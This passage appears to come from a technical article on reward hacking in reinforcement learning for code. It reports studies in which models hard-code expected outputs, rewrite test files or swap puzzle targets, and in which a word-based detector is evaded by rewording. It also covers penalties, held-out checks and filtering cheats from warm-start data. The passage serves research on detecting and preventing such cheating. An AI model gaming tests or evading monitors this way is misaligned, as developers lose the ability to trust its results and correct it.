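With λ = 0.5, a program that cheats and gets the highest detector score still earns 0.5, while an honest failure earns about 0, so the policy does better by cheating on any problem it can't solve. With λ = 1 both earn about the same, and with λ = 10 the cheating program earns −9. As with a hard limit on size, the penalty has to make every violation earn less than every legal output, including legal outputs that fail.

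A large weight λ requires a detector that gives honest programs scores very close to zero. At λ = 10, an honest program that passes its tests but has a detector score of 0.15 earns −0.5, less than an honest program that fails its tests and has a detector score of 0.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the larger Qwen3-14B. Cheating made up 95.9% of passing programs in ordinary training and 4.0% in a separate run with λ = 10. In the second run, 37.6% of all attempts passed without cheating.

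The prompt in these experiments told the policy that printing the expected outputs for the example inputs counted as success, so these figures don't measure how often models cheat in normal use. With a neutral prompt, Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. The detector also has to be retested in each new setting. On a different set of problems with a planted loophole, the AUC of the version described above dropped to 0.63, while another version reached 0.92.

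A detector based only on the words in a program did much worse as a penalty. At the start it separated cheating from honest programs well, with an AUC of 0.96. By step 240 the AUC had fallen to 0.14, so the detector usually scored honest programs higher than cheating ones. The policy had changed the wording of its programs and kept cheating. Cheats made up 46% of the passing programs in training, and the detector gave only five of 344 such cheats a score of at least 0.5.

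One simple detector did hold up for the same 240 steps, with cheating at 1.2%. It used 22 features of the code's structure and its fixed values. Changing the words in a program is easy, but a program that hard-codes its answers has to contain those answers somewhere. With longer training, the model might still learn to evade this detector or the one based on internal computations.

### Checks that training never uses

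Training can lower a detector's scores either by stopping the policy from cheating or by making its cheating harder to detect. To tell these apart, a developer needs a check that has no influence on the reward, so that the policy isn't rewarded for evading it. A developer who had followed only the word-based detector's scores would have concluded that cheating had almost disappeared, but Jiang and colleagues ran their own detector on the same programs without using it for training, and it flagged 96% of the cheats.

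Jiang and colleagues also ran 12 hidden tests for each problem and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the programs that passed the visible tests had cheated. These two checks measure different things. In the runs with λ = 10, 27.4% of all attempts were honest passes, but only 15.6% of all attempts were honest passes that also passed the hidden tests, so more than two fifths of the honest passes were wrong programs that the visible tests had failed to catch. Jiang and colleagues also found 150 attempts that passed the hidden tests despite taking a shortcut. Nearly all of these added special cases for the visible inputs to a program that already worked.

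A held-out check is most informative if its errors are unrelated to those of the training reward. GPT-5.4 isn't fully independent, because the detector was trained on its labels and may make the same errors. A human annotator, assisted by a language model, reviewed 305 attempts and agreed with the labels on 97% of them. The hidden tests don't depend on anyone's judgement of what counts as cheating.

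Rodriguez and colleagues' results for drawings from captions are harder to interpret for this reason. On illustrations not used to train the policy, the average rating from a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters rose from 3.63 to 3.95 out of 5 after reinforcement learning. The training reward also came from a Qwen2.5 model, so part of the increase may reflect preferences that the two judges share. The CLIP score barely changed, from 29.05 to 29.06, but Rodriguez and colleagues consider CLIP poorly suited to such abstract drawings. Ratings from people or an unrelated model would be better evidence.

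A held-out check also loses some of its value each time a developer uses it to choose a penalty weight or decide when to stop training, because this partly selects for runs that did well on the check by chance. Developers can avoid this by keeping a final set of tests that nobody consults until all these choices are made.

### Cheating examples in a warm start

A policy can also learn to cheat before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a puzzle in which the model must combine all the given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can change both files, so it can pass by rewriting the test or by replacing the target with an easier number. The training reward depended on the test file and the format of the answer. A separate calculation,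 not used in training, showed whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

For the warm start, Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were cheats that passed by manipulating the test, so the filter couldn't remove them.

Without the warm start, only two of the eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After the warm start, the other models still almost never cheated at first, but most began to within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating in 96% of its answers. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B remained near zero throughout.

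A few examples can matter this much partly because GRPO gives rare successes large advantages, so even an occasional cheat among honest failures is strongly reinforced. The examples may also have been especially harmful because o4-mini cheated on puzzles it couldn't solve, where the policy is least likely to produce honest successes that compete with the cheat.

The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen them, almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without a warm start, always changed the target number.

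Cheating appeared sooner when the warm-start data contained more examples of it. Khalifa and colleagues built warm-start sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheating examples, and tested them on three models with about 3 billion parameters. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of around 80% with every set, but took longer with the 5% set. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set and at 45% to 52% with the 10% and 20% sets.

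The habit also carried over to other tasks. A monitoring model checked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's programs for HumanEval's Python problems for answers copied from the visible tests. Among the programs that passed those tests, the share it flagged rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards. On the puzzles, the policy had learned to rewrite the test file, so it couldn't have copied this method from them.

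Khalifa and colleagues then tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Adding a strict instruction not to change the tests stopped the cheating, but the model also stopped solving puzzles. Mild penalties worked better. Cutting the reward for a cheating answer from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 brought cheating below 20% while the model kept improving.

That seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' results, where a penalty of 0.5 had almost no effect. A likely reason is that the puzzles were easier to solve honestly. In a group with six honest solutions and two cheats that earn 0.25, the cheats score below the group mean, so training discourages them. If the other six rollouts fail instead, the cheats score above the mean and training reinforces them. Mild penalties can therefore work when honest successes are common, but a policy that rarely succeeds needs a penalty large enough to make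 cheating score lower than failing.

Removing the cheating solutions before the warm start kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy. The developer needs a reliable way to check the examples, but has to run the check only once.

The same precaution applies to drawings. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 SVG files from a larger model and keeps those with the highest CLIP scores. If a dozen of the 1,000 have the caption written into the picture, this filter will probably keep all twelve, so the developer has to check separately for writing before using the files for a warm start.
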